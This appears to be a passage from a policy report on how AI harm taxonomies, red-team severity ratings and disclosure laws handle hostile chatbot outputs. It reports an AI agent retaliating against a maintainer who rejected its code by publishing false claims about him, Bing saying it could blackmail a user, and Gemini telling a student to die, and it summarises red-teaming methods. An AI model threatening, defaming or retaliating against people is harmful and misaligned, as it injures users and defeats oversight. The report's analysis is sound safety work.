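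The standard is a poor fit for threats made by a chatbot itself. It lists threats, intimidation and psychological abuse among nonviolent crimes, and a response is unacceptable if it would "enable, encourage, or endorse" such a crime. This wording suits a chatbot that helps a user threaten someone else. When Bing told Seth Lazar that it could blackmail him, it was not clearly enabling, encouraging or endorsing a crime, although many annotators would probably stretch "endorse" to cover it. Annotators also tend to mark truly ambiguous responses as benign, so they could let a veiled threat pass.

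Stories are exempt, so a chatbot that should not encourage a bank robbery can still write a scene in which one robber urges another to go through with it. In the parking experiment, ChatGPT's threat to key a car would presumably be acceptable for the same reason.

AILuminate could classify Gemini's message but would be unlikely to elicit one like it. Each test consists of one prompt and one response. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users asking for something hazardous, whereas Reddy only wanted help with his homework. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that single prompts miss hazards that emerge over a longer conversation.

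Zhang, Ren and de Rijke (2020), in *Detecting and Classifying Malevolent Dialogue Responses*, designed a taxonomy specifically for hostile chatbots. It has 17 categories based on negative emotions, harmful behaviour and unethical values, and groups related ones together. Insults include blame and arrogance, hate includes disgust and detachment ("Get away from me"), and threats include violence and dominance. Even giving orders counts as dominance, so this idea of a threat is much broader than Schiller's. Other categories include anger, jealousy, obscenity, deceit, invasion of privacy and lack of concern.

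To check the categories, the researchers gave 30 people who had used chatbots an explanation and examples of each. The participants rated how strongly they agreed that such a response would make the chatbot less credible, make them uncomfortable, or make them end the conversation or stop using the chatbot.

| Reaction | Categories for which participants generally agreed, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Chatbot is not credible | 13 |
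| Discomfort | 15 |
| Would end the conversation | 17 |
| Would stop using the chatbot | 17 |

Participants agreed most strongly that they would end the conversation in response to violence, blame and invasion of privacy. They were neutral on whether an arrogant chatbot lacked credibility, but strongly agreed that they would stop using one. These results are reasonable evidence that people dislike all 17 kinds of response, but weak evidence of harm, because participants imagined their reactions to categories with names like "violence" and nobody asked them whether the chatbot seemed to mean what it wrote.

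Gemini's message has no obvious place even in this taxonomy. The "self-hurt" category covers chatbots that express a wish to harm themselves, not those that tell a user to die. This is surprising, because the paper's examples include Amazon's assistant Alexa urging a user to kill themselves "for the greater good". An annotator would probably label Gemini's message as violence or arrogance.

Zhang, Li and colleagues studied Replika conversations and developed a taxonomy of companion harms with six kinds of harmful behaviour: harassment, verbal abuse, encouraging self-harm, misinformation, privacy violations and relational transgressions, such as controlling a user or claiming to have been unfaithful. The last kind makes sense only within a relationship. The researchers also recorded whether Replika started the harmful behaviour or went along with what the user had started, which helps to separate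 abuse from role-play.

### Sorting by cause

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues built, is a database that classifies each risk by subject and cause. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* lists 24 subjects and classifies causes by whether an AI or a human was responsible, whether the risk was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. A risk is intentional if it results from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and unintentional if the outcome was unexpected.

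The AI Incident Database uses this scheme, among others, to classify its entries. In *Incident 845*, software classified the Gemini message as "exposure to toxic content", caused by an AI and unintentional. That is probably correct, but it leaves out most of what frightened Reddy. Toxic content also includes profanity and pornography, so Yuanbao's "Get lost" could receive the same code as a message asking someone to die. The code for intent describes how the output came about, so a researcher could not use it to find messages that recipients experienced as deliberate.

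The attack on Shambaugh is harder to classify, and the database's page on it shows no MIT classification. The agent was presumably trying to get its code accepted. If it expected the post to damage Shambaugh's reputation, the harm was intentional, and the best subject might be "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". But whoever classifies the attack would first have to decide whether an agent can expect anything in the relevant sense. If the operator ordered the attack, a human caused it, and the category for targeted manipulation fits better. The definition of toxic content fits poorly either way, because it concerns content shown to users, and Shambaugh never used the agent.

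*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) divides the causes of AI incidents into six types. The intentional types are misuse, attacks on AI systems, and systems designed to do harm. The unintentional types are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which results from using a system in an unsuitable context. Hoffmann derived the types from more than 200 incidents and checked them on a random sample of 200.

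Hoffmann also recognises that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard between accidental and deliberate harm. She treats harm as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. That is a sensible rule for sorting hundreds of incidents, but it could understate the responsibility of an operator who tells an agent not to ask before it acts. Shambaugh did not rule out that a person was behind the attack, and a database that allows only one cause per incident would have to omit that possibility.

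### Sorting by damage and by victim

Other schemes start with what happened to the victim. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Health includes mental health, and harm to a person's reputation counts as a violation of their rights.

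Reddy's fear could therefore make the Gemini message an incident. The definition sets no minimum level of harm, so even a brief upset might qualify. The message could also have contributed to a suicide, which makes it a serious hazard, the OECD's term for an event that could plausibly lead to death or other grave harm.

The OECD's monitor makes the same distinction between actual and possible harm. Its entry *Google Gemini Implicated in User Suicide and Mass Misinformation, Prompts Safeguards* (2026) classes a report of Gemini coaching a user towards suicide as an incident because harm had occurred. Another entry classes a test of AI-written video summaries on YouTube as a hazard because the summaries might reduce creators' income but had not yet done so.

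*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) gives psychological harm a much smaller role. Its framework, written for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm. In the version that CSET applied to the AI Incident Database, any physical injury counts as tangible harm, even scraped skin. The only intangible harms this version records are detrimental content, discrimination and violations of rights. A day of fear would therefore go unrecorded unless it led to something tangible, such as a bill for treatment.

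This version lists insults and threats of violence as examples of detrimental content. But according to the field's definition in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, such content "in itself is often not harmful" and matters because it can lead to injury, damage or loss. This is close to Strawson's argument that an insult injures no one if nobody meant it, though CSET's reason is practical. Hoffmann and Frase found that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. They give the example of an AI-controlled camera at a Scottish football match that kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this a disappointment for the fans, while others might say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

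Deciding who was harmed can also be difficult. The AI Incident Database lists Reddy and "Gemini users" as harmed by the Gemini message, although the other users never received it. It does not name his sister, who did receive it. For the attack on Shambaugh, it also lists open-source maintainers and everyone who uses matplotlib or GitHub, the website that hosts matplotlib's code. These lists seem to mix people who were hurt with people who might have reason to worry.

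### Three outputs under seven schemes

The table below classifies the Gemini message, the attack on Shambaugh and a role-play in which a chatbot, at a user's request, plays an angry driver who threatens another character. The MIT classification of the Gemini message comes from an actual record. The others are based on each scheme's definitions. CSET says it annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, so it could not have classified any recent case itself.

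| Scheme | Gemini message | Attack on Shambaugh | Threat in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Suicide and self-harm | Defamation, if the claims are verifiably false, but the benchmark tests only chatbots | Acceptable |
| Malevolent dialogue | Violence or arrogance | Blame, arrogance and deceit | Violence |
| Companion harms | Verbal abuse and self-harm | No clear place | Harassment, started by the user |
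| MIT repository | Toxic content, caused by AI, unintentional | Several possible subjects, with cause and intent disputed | Toxic content at most, requested by a human |
| Hoffmann's mechanisms | AI failure | AI failure, failure of oversight or misuse | None |
| CSET | Detrimental content, no tangible harm | Detrimental content, no tangible harm unless he lost money | Detrimental content, no tangible harm |
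| OECD | Incident and serious hazard | Incident, through harm to reputation | Neither |

The CSET version records almost nothing of Reddy's experience. The false claims, insults and possible motive in the attack on Shambaugh fall into different categories, and none of the schemes has a category for an agent retaliating against someone who blocked it. The role-play threat looks harmful under the schemes based mainly on wording, but harmless under those where the setting or the result counts.

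Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because a company testing a chatbot needs to know which responses to prevent, while a government counting incidents needs to know who was hurt. But the schemes also differ because one category is used to answer several questions. The label "unintentional toxic content" describes the cause and the words of Gemini's message, and a reader could easily assume that it also describes how serious the message was.

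### Recording cause, meaning and consequences

Databases could avoid some of this confusion by separately recording what caused the output, what the recipient reasonably took it to mean, and what could follow. They would still record any harm that occurred, as they do now.

| | Cause | Reasonable meaning | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini message** | Unexplained model failure, with no known request for abuse | The reader is worthless and should die | Fear and lost sleep, or self-harm by someone at risk |
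| **Attack on Shambaugh** | An agent left to act alone, or possibly an operator's order | Shambaugh is prejudiced and insecure, and the public should know | Readers believe false claims, or the agent publishes more |
| **Threat in role-play** | A user's request for fiction | One character threatens another | Usually nothing |

The entry for cause could list more than one possible cause and how likely each is. The entry for meaning would describe what the message conveyed, including whom it addressed and whether it described future harm. A coder could fill in this entry without deciding whether a machine can intend anything. The entry for what could follow would cover possible actions by the source, the recipient and anyone else who reads the output.

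Suppose the user copies the driver's threat from the role-play and sends it to a neighbour. Every entry changes. The cause now includes a person who chose to send a threat, the neighbour can reasonably take it as one, and the possible consequences depend on what the sender is able and willing to do. A taxonomy based on wording alone would treat the two messages as identical.

More entries give annotators more to disagree about, and many news reports leave out the details needed to complete them. But judging meaning may be easier than it sounds. Zhang, Ren and de Rijke had pairs of workers sort the messages in 6,000 Twitter dialogues into the study's categories. The workers, who had passed a test on the definitions, reached a kappa of 0.80 overall and 0.74 on the hostile messages (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). These results suggest that people who share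 clear definitions can agree fairly well about hostile language, although classifying a tweet is not the same as judging how its recipient would take it.

### The reasonable recipient

The most serious objection to treating perceived harm as harm is that there could be no limit to what qualifies. Someone can feel insulted by a refusal, a correction or a curt answer about train times. If every such feeling counts, a database will fill up with trivial complaints, and a company will be unable to know in advance which outputs to prevent.

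A reasonable-recipient test would limit this. An assessor would ask how an ordinary person in the recipient's position would take the message, given the earlier conversation and what the recipient knew about the source. An ordinary student would take Gemini's message as personal abuse. An ordinary user who had asked for an angry driver would not feel threatened by one, and few people would take a polite refusal as an attack.

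The test could also exclude too much, so "reasonable" should describe how people typically understand a message, not how a perfectly detached reader would. A strict assessor might otherwise argue that nobody could reasonably take offence at a chatbot, because a reasonable person knows chatbots mean nothing. But people can understand a message as contemptuous without believing that its source feels contempt, and the evidence from exclusion games and rude chatbots shows that ordinary people can feel hurt by a source they know to be a machine.

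In *Counterman*, the Supreme Court required more than a similar test because it worried about self-censorship. That worry is weaker here because nobody goes to prison over a database entry. A company worried about its record could still make a chatbot refuse to write crime fiction, but judging messages in context should reduce that risk.

In doubtful cases, assessors could show the whole conversation to a panel and report how many people took the message as hostile and directed at the reader. If 24 out of 30 did, the share in the population the panel represents would probably be between about 63% and 90%. A panel of that size can distinguish a clear attack from an unusual reading, but it can't settle a close case.

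The test works badly for vulnerable people, such as young children or people who already believe they are being followed. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, Leah comes to harm after a chatbot advises her to "regain discipline". This case would probably not meet a test based on an average reader, because the advice sounds harsh at worst.

Assessors could partly correct for this by choosing a more specific recipient. For a children's app, they could ask how an ordinary child would take the message. AILuminate already distinguishes between audiences for sexual content, which testers can ignore for some products but not for those aimed at children. Choosing a specific recipient is less helpful for a general chatbot, because its users have many different histories and its developer often cannot tell who they are.

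The better protection is to apply the test only to what a message meant, not to what could follow. Negligence law in many countries makes a similar distinction. A court judges a person's conduct by what was reasonable, but someone who has wrongfully injured an unusually fragile victim must usually pay for the full injury. Likewise, an assessor could record that most people would find a message mildly rude and also that it could seriously harm someone with an eating disorder. Recording possible harm separately would also cover cases where a chatbot gently agrees with a user's delusion.

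Even then, judging messages one at a time will miss harm that builds up. A companion that belittles its user slightly every day for six months might never send a message that an ordinary reader would call abusive. Hoffmann notes that the effects of AI companions on human relationships rarely appear as individual incidents, and leaves them out of her analysis. The OECD's definition is broader, because an incident can be a "series of events". An assessor could therefore treat the six months as one case and ask how an ordinary person would take the whole conversation, if there is a record of it.

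## How red teams rate severity, and what the ratings miss

After a company categorizes a hostile output, it usually uses a severity rating to decide how bad the output is and how soon to fix it. Much of what companies rate comes from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke a system. The testers are in nearly the opposite position from Reddy, who wanted help with his homework and had no warning.

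### How a rating is made

In an early red-teaming exercise at Anthropic, the same people provoked the outputs and scored them. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues asked 324 crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly". At each turn of a short conversation, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Afterwards, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attempts and considered about 35% of them successful.

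These ratings measured how well an attack had worked, not how much harm the output might do. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They also asked workers how harmful the replies were, but saw no clear pattern in the answers and did not report them. The workers' choices between replies were more useful. The researchers trained a model on them to score harmfulness automatically, then used its scores to train safer assistants.

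Red-teamers' instructions affect which outputs they have to rate. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) varied the instructions for automated red-teaming and found differences in both the attacks and the harms uncovered. A team that tries to elicit threats will probably get some, but it will learn little about how often a student asking a homework question might receive one.

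Companies also use software to score text. Microsoft's *Harm categories* sets out the scale behind one of its content filters, which rates text from 0 to 7 for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It includes these examples:

| Level | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Hate | "I hate you." |
| 2 | Self-harm | "Oedipus stabbed his eyes in despair." |
| 3 | Violence | "Some people just need to be slapped." |
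| 4 | Violence | Threats of violent acts |
| 5 | Self-harm | "Go kill yourself, you are worthless." |
| 7 | Violence | A plan to phone in a bomb threat to a hospital, with explosives ready |

Gemini's message to Reddy closely resembles the example at level 5. It would be medium on Microsoft's shorter scale, which merges neighbouring levels into safe, low, medium and high. Microsoft's customers use these levels to decide what their filters should block.

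The severity levels are supposed to reflect the consequences of showing the text to someone. But the published examples are mostly single sentences with no information about the reader or conversation, and "Go kill yourself" could be a line from a play or a message to a teenager.

Microsoft handles reports of faults in its own products differently. Its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) extended the company's system for ranking security flaws to cover AI. Microsoft now rates a flaw as critical if an attacker could use it to steal another user's data without that user doing anything, and as important if the user would first have to click on something. It doesn't rate the severity of content problems such as threats, insults and encouragement of self-harm, and only classifies them as in or out of scope for investigation.

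A report of a message like Gemini's would therefore qualify for investigation but have no severity rating to set its priority. This makes some sense, because it is easier to predict what a thief can do with stolen data than how a stranger will take an insult. But someone still has to decide which report to handle first, and without ratings they may choose the most shocking one.

Anthropic proposed another kind of score in June 2026, for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the proposal is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws in ordinary software, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping draft it. Such a score would presumably help little with abuse that nobody tried to provoke.

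### What people consider severe

Social media companies have had to rank harmful content for much longer. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, interviewed 40 experts, most of whom worked on content moderation or policy, and 12 ordinary social media users. Each participant sorted 20 cards from most to least severe, explaining their choices as they went. The cards described content such as harassment, urging people to kill themselves and credible threats of murder, rather than showing real examples, which the researchers thought would be unethical.

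Participants talked about four types of harm: physical, emotional, relational (damage to someone's reputation or relationships) and financial. Most thought physical harm could be the most severe, though one expert warned that people "way underplay emotional harms". The paper describes nine factors that affected how severe a harm seemed, though it gives the total as eight.

| Factor | How it affected severity | Participants who raised it |
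|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Targets usually suffer more than people who only see the content | All 52 |
| Medium | Images and video are worse than text, in the view of 27 participants | All 52 |
| Agency | Harm is worse if the person had no choice about taking part | 34 |
| Intent | Harm is worse if it seems deliberate | 31 |
| Scale | Harm is worse with more victims or more attackers | 26 |
| Experience | People gave higher ratings to harms they had been through | 22 |
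| Urgency | Harm is worse if someone has to act quickly | 22 |
| Vulnerability | Harm is worse if the target is, for example, a child | 22 |
| Sphere | People disagreed on whether public or private harm is worse | 14 |

Intent here means intent as the target or a viewer perceives it, so the term could apply to a chatbot. Eighteen participants thought harmless intentions could matter more than the effect, mostly for mild content such as parents' photos of a child in the bath. Thirteen thought the effect mattered more, especially when the harm was serious. By their reasoning, a message that drove someone to hurt themselves would be hardly more excusable if a chatbot had written it.

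A requested threat seems less serious because the user chose to read it. Reddy had not made that choice, unlike someone who asks a chatbot to play a murderer.

Rarity did not make content seem less severe to participants, which is a good reason to keep severity separate from frequency. But the study concerned content that people post, and it provides no weights for combining the factors, so a company can use it to decide what to ask about an output but not to turn the answers into a score.

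### How much raters disagree

Ganguli and colleagues checked their workers' ratings by having three reviewers rate 1,000 of the attacks. On the scale from 0 to 4, the reviewers and the original attacker agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.32. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's ratings. People who had provoked an output apparently judged it somewhat differently from people who only read it, though we don't know which group's judgments were closer to an ordinary recipient's.

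Experts and the public can also disagree about whether a reply is unsafe. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate chatbot replies from 350 conversations in which testers had tried to provoke the chatbot. They excluded 19 raters for poor work and compared the majority view of the rest with that of in-house safety experts. The two differed on 34% of conversations. In 30% of conversations, only the experts considered the reply unsafe, and in the other 4%, only the crowd did.

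The crowd didn't necessarily miss real dangers, because "unsafe" covered taking political sides and promoting brands as well as hateful or dangerous content. The experts write the company's safety guidelines, so they should be better at spotting a breach of the rules, but they may be no better at judging how much a reply would hurt someone.

According to Aroyo and colleagues, most rating tasks use only three to five people per conversation. If 40% of the public would call a reply unsafe, a majority of a three-person panel will call it unsafe about 35% of the time. A majority of 104 raters would do so less than 2% of the time. A small panel's rating of a borderline insult therefore depends partly on which raters happen to be chosen.

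Raters may agree on which outputs are worse while disagreeing on how bad any of them is. For *DisaBench* (2026), four people rated prompts involving harm to disabled people. Their median harmfulness scores ranged from 2 to 4, yet they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (correlation 0.99). If this holds for hostile outputs, a company can trust a ranking of its problems more than a rule such as "fix everything above 3".

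Some studies report much better agreement. The 17 raters in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) scored replies on a five-point harm scale and reached about 0.8 on alpha, a measure similar to kappa. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), raters almost never gave wildly different scores, and most of their disagreements were between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful". Many insults probably fall near that boundary, so raters may disagree about insults even when their overall agreement is high.

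Language models cost less than human raters, but their agreement with people is easy to overestimate. *MHSafeEval* (2026) used a model to score the severity of harmful replies in simulated counselling from 1 to 5, then checked 100 of its judgements against two experts. The model agreed with one expert 87% of the time. Most of the replies were harmful, so two raters who usually answered "harmful" would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33. The experts judged only whether each reply was harmful, so the check could not show whether replies scored 4 were worse than those scored 3.

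Models may also avoid the highest scores. *StereoTales* (2026) compared harm ratings from people and 23 language models on 1,580 stereotypes and found that the models avoided the top of the scale more than people did. If a company set its threshold for urgent action using human ratings and then switched to model ratings, some of the worst outputs could fall below the threshold.

Some disagreement reflects who the raters are. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that people's backgrounds and values affected how heavily they weighed particular kinds of harm. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared ratings of content about various groups by members of those groups and by outsiders. Outsiders more often missed harm in content about Asian people, but in content about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, they more often saw harm that members did not. A company therefore can't correct for outsiders by raising or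 lowering all their scores.

### Why testers may underrate abuse

A tester who asks for abuse expects to get it, has probably read a lot of it already, and has little reason to take it personally. Reddy, like the testers, knew that the source was a machine. The more important difference is probably that he was surprised and felt singled out, whereas a tester who has spent ten minutes trying to provoke a phrase like "You and only you" will find it less convincing.

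Nobody seems to have measured whether red-teamers rate hostile outputs as less severe than unsuspecting recipients would. Research on how people judge wrongdoing offers some indirect evidence. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments in which people judged a misdeed less severely after reading the same description of it several times. For *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, researchers texted 607 adults headlines about corporate misconduct during their daily lives. After 15 days, participants rated those misdeeds as less unethical than new ones.

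But such effects can be small. In one experiment with about 1,000 people, the average rating of how unethical the misdeeds were fell only from 70.5 to 68.7. Participants also read the same messages repeatedly, whereas testers mostly read different ones. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, which is closer to the testers' situation, cites survey and experimental evidence that hate speech desensitises people who keep encountering it.

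Being the target may have the opposite effect. *SEM analysis of agreement with regulating online hate speech* found that victims of hate speech were more aware of the harm it does. Not all red-teamers get used to the work, either. Those in the exercise by Ganguli and colleagues generally enjoyed it, but *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes others who reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts even though they knew they were dealing with a machine. Such testers might rate abuse more harshly over time.

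A company could cheaply test whether a tester's severity ratings change over the week. It could collect pairs of equally hostile transcripts, randomly assign one from each pair to the start of the tester's week and the other to the end, and compare the scores. Using different transcripts would keep familiarity from affecting the second score. The company could also have people who do no red-teaming rate both transcripts, to see whether their scores are closer to the tester's early or late ones.

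### When a shocking transcript spreads

A company can also overrate an output's severity because it received a lot of publicity. Gemini's message had two recipients at most, Reddy and his sister, but a huge number of people later read it in the news. In Scheuerman and colleagues' terms, those readers were viewers, not targets. Some may have found the message upsetting, but they knew it wasn't addressed to them. Counting each reader as if they had been in Reddy's position would greatly exaggerate the harm.

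The reverse mistake is to ignore them. A frightened viewer still counts, and a widely shared "please die" could reach someone at risk.

News coverage of a threat is also little evidence of how often such threats occur. Suppose a company searches 100 million replies and finds only the threat that made the news. The true rate could plausibly be from about one in four billion to one in 18 million. The company would have to search far more replies, or run many more tests, to narrow that range.

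It is unclear how often companies overrate viral transcripts, or by how much. People seem to expect content to affect others more than themselves. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, most annotators rated harm to others higher than harm to themselves. This tendency could lead staff to overestimate how upset the public will be. But Effron's results suggest that a transcript could seem less outrageous the more often people see it.

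### A model of expected harm

The following model separates how often a message occurs from how people take it. It is original to this report, and all the numbers in the example are invented.

Expected harm = exposures × rate × [p × H1 + (1 − p) × H0]

Exposures are the conversations in which an output could occur, and the rate is the share of them in which it does. p is the chance that the recipient believes the message is sincere. H1 is the harm if they do, and H0 is the harm if they don't. Harm can be measured in any unit, as long as the same one is used throughout.

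A chatbot playing the killer in a horror story the user asked for might promise to cut the user's throat. Another might tell a user, during an ordinary conversation about homework, that people only put up with them out of pity.

| | Requested role-play threat | Unprovoked personal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of the words alone, from 0 to 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Exposures per month | 1 million | 1 billion |
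| Rate | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1 million |
| Hostile messages per month | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| p | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| H1 | 20 | 10 |
| H0 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected harm per message | 0.02 | 6 |
| **Expected harm per month** | **1,000** | **6,000** |

A rater who saw only the words would rate the threat as more severe than the personal attack. If the company multiplied each rating by the number of messages, the threat would seem 125 times as serious. In the model, the personal attack does six times as much harm as the threat in total and 300 times as much per message, because almost everyone who asks for a killer's threat knows it is part of a story.

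H0 is above zero for the personal attack because people can be hurt by a source they know has no intent, as the experiments on exclusion suggest. It is zero for the role-play because users wanted the threat. A company could make H0 negative to reflect users' enjoyment.

The values of p are guesses. The personal attack's monthly harm ranges from 2,000 at p = 0 to 10,000 at p = 1, so it always exceeds the role-play's 1,000. The role-play's p matters far more because there are so many role-play messages. If 0.6% of users took the role-play threat as meant, instead of 0.1%, the two totals would be equal.

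A company unsure of the ranking should therefore study its role-play users first. If it surveyed 500 chosen at random and none had believed a threat was meant, the share of all its role-play users who had would probably be below about 0.6%. That would be just enough to support the ranking, if the other numbers were right.

Averages can also hide harm, because the people most likely to take a message as meant may be the ones it hurts most. Suppose that p is 0.5 and H1 is 10 for 99% of recipients, and that p is 1 and H1 is 500 for the other 1%. Ignoring H0, the expected harm is 9.95 per message, but multiplying the average p by the average H1 gives only about 7.5. The error would be larger if recipients differed more.

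### Adding capability

The model so far covers only harm that comes from receiving the message. An agent that can publish posts or send email can do further harm whether or not the recipient sees any intent in its words. To allow for this, add a term for capability:

Expected harm = exposures × rate × [p × H1 + (1 − p) × H0 + q × C]

Here q is the chance that the source, or someone behind it, goes on to do something harmful, and C is how much harm that would do. For a chatbot with nobody behind it and no access to anything outside the conversation, q is zero.

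Suppose the agent making the personal attack has a 1% chance of going on to publish false claims about the user, with a harm of 1,000. This adds 10 to the harm per message, raising it from 6 to 16. It also makes perceived intent relatively less important. As p goes from 0 to 1, harm per message now rises from 12 to 20, which is less than double, whereas it rose fivefold, from 2 to 10, without the added term.

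Capability can also change the ranking. If the killer in the horror role-play had a one in 10,000 chance of using the agent's tools to do the user harm of the same size, the role-play's monthly total would rise from 1,000 to 6,000, equal to the total for the personal attack from a chatbot that can only converse.

A company should still report the two parts separately, because they need different remedies. Better training might make an agent less abusive, while requiring approval before it publishes anything would limit what it can do. With a single score, a harmless chatbot that frightens people could also get the same rating as a polite agent that spreads false quotations.

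The model's main weakness is that nobody can measure H1 or C precisely, so its ranking is only as good as the guesses for them. People may also reasonably object to putting a sleepless night and a suicide on the same scale. But assessors who rate words alone make assumptions too, about how recipients will take them, and with the model they at least have to write those assumptions down.

### Better severity ratings

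Raters should see what the recipient saw, including the earlier conversation and any request for the message. They should also know who is likely to use the product and what the system can do. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much information about users matters by having a language model rate the safety of health and financial advice from three chatbots, with and without a profile of the user. The same replies averaged about 5 out of 7 ("safe") with no profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile described a highly vulnerable user. For the least vulnerable users, the replies scored 5 or 6.

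The study did not check the ratings against those of human experts, and bad financial advice is not abuse. A similar drop is plausible for hostile messages, but its size may differ. Adding personal details to users' questions, including details that people said they would be likely to mention, did not fully close the gap. The conversation alone may therefore not give raters enough information, and they should consider several kinds of reader.

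Companies should also get ratings from people who resemble the likely recipients. For a homework assistant, ratings from students matter more than ratings from security staff. Raters could say how harmful a message would be if it appeared in their own chat, and whether the source seemed to mean it. Their answers to the second question would give a rough estimate of p. Because the raters would only be imagining the experience, the estimate would probably be too low for someone taken by surprise.

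People from groups that a chatbot might insult can recognise harms that others miss, but the work may hurt them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) recommends safeguards during and after the sessions, including long-term support, because distress can appear late. It also warns against simply copying tools from content moderation. For example, greyscale can make disturbing images easier to look at without impairing raters' judgement, but heavy blurring can hide what they need to assess. For harms to people in crisis, consulting clinicians would be safer than asking those people to read abuse.

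Finally, companies should report the score for the worst-affected group alongside the average. The average can hide serious harm to a few people, but a small group can get an extreme score by chance. Suppose a company has ten groups of 20 raters, and 20% of people in every group would call a message harmful. More often than not, at least 35% of the raters in one or more groups will call it harmful. The company should choose its groups in advance and check a surprising result with new raters from the same group before acting on it.

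## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Lawmakers in the European Union and 12 American states now require companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. Such a notice corrects the mistaken belief that a chatbot is a person. Reddy already knew he was using a chatbot, so a notice could have helped him only if it did more than tell him that.

### What the law requires

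Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots and other interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed other parts of the Act but not this date, as the law firm Cobalt points out. The only Article 50 duty it delayed was the one to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add these marks.

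California and New York have laws in force on companion chatbots, which can keep up a relationship with a user over many conversations. The table compares the EU's rule with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025).

| | Who must get a notice | What it must convey | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Anyone interacting with the system, unless its nature is obvious | That they are interacting with an AI system, in no fixed wording | By the first interaction |
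| California | Users who might reasonably think the chatbot is human, and all users known to be minors | That the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" | No set time for adults, and at least every three hours for known minors, with a reminder to take a break |
| New York | All users of AI companions | That the user "is not communicating with a human" | At the start, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a long session |

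*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 state laws require disclosure, though nine do not take effect until 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Connecticut and Washington will require reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. California's bill originally included reminders every three hours for everyone, but amendments limited them to known minors, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

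In its non-binding guidelines, the European Commission says it thinks one prominent notice will usually be enough. It expects companies to add reminders in riskier settings, such as companion apps and conversations with children or people in distress.

None of the three notice rules mentions insults or threats. The stated purpose of the EU's rule is to help people make informed decisions and avoid relying too much on AI. California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) describes an early version of that state's bill as a response to emotional manipulation, particularly in conversations about self-harm. New York's rule was a response to concern about attachment.

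Other parts of these laws are more relevant to the Gemini case. California requires companies to have a protocol for preventing companion chatbots from producing suicide or self-harm content. If a court treated a general assistant like Gemini as a companion chatbot, that requirement would cover a message asking a user to die. New York's protocol, quoted in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1701*, refers users to a crisis service when they express suicidal thoughts. Reddy had expressed none, so it would not have helped him.

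### The prediction

If CASA is right that people respond socially to machines even when they know they are machines, a notice would probably not prevent most of the hurt. It would correct the beliefs of users who thought a person was typing, such as the Replika reviewers who suspected that the company's staff were writing the messages, but it would make little difference to everyone else.

A rough calculation from Ludlage's results suggests that the average benefit could be small. Rudeness raised negative emotions by 0.90 points when people thought it came from a chatbot and by 1.41 when they thought it came from a person. If 5% of a chatbot's users thought they were talking to a person, and a notice corrected all of them, the average rise would fall from about 0.93 points to 0.90.

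New York's reminders are based on a different idea. Alex Bores, a state lawmaker quoted in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), said that people know a chatbot is an AI, but "you start to treat it like it is a human". He hoped a reminder would interrupt this. His view is close to Nass and Moon's account of mindlessness, in which people know the relevant facts but do not use them. If they are right, a reminder could help someone who already knows they are talking to a machine, provided it arrives when they need it.

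### Explaining how a chatbot works

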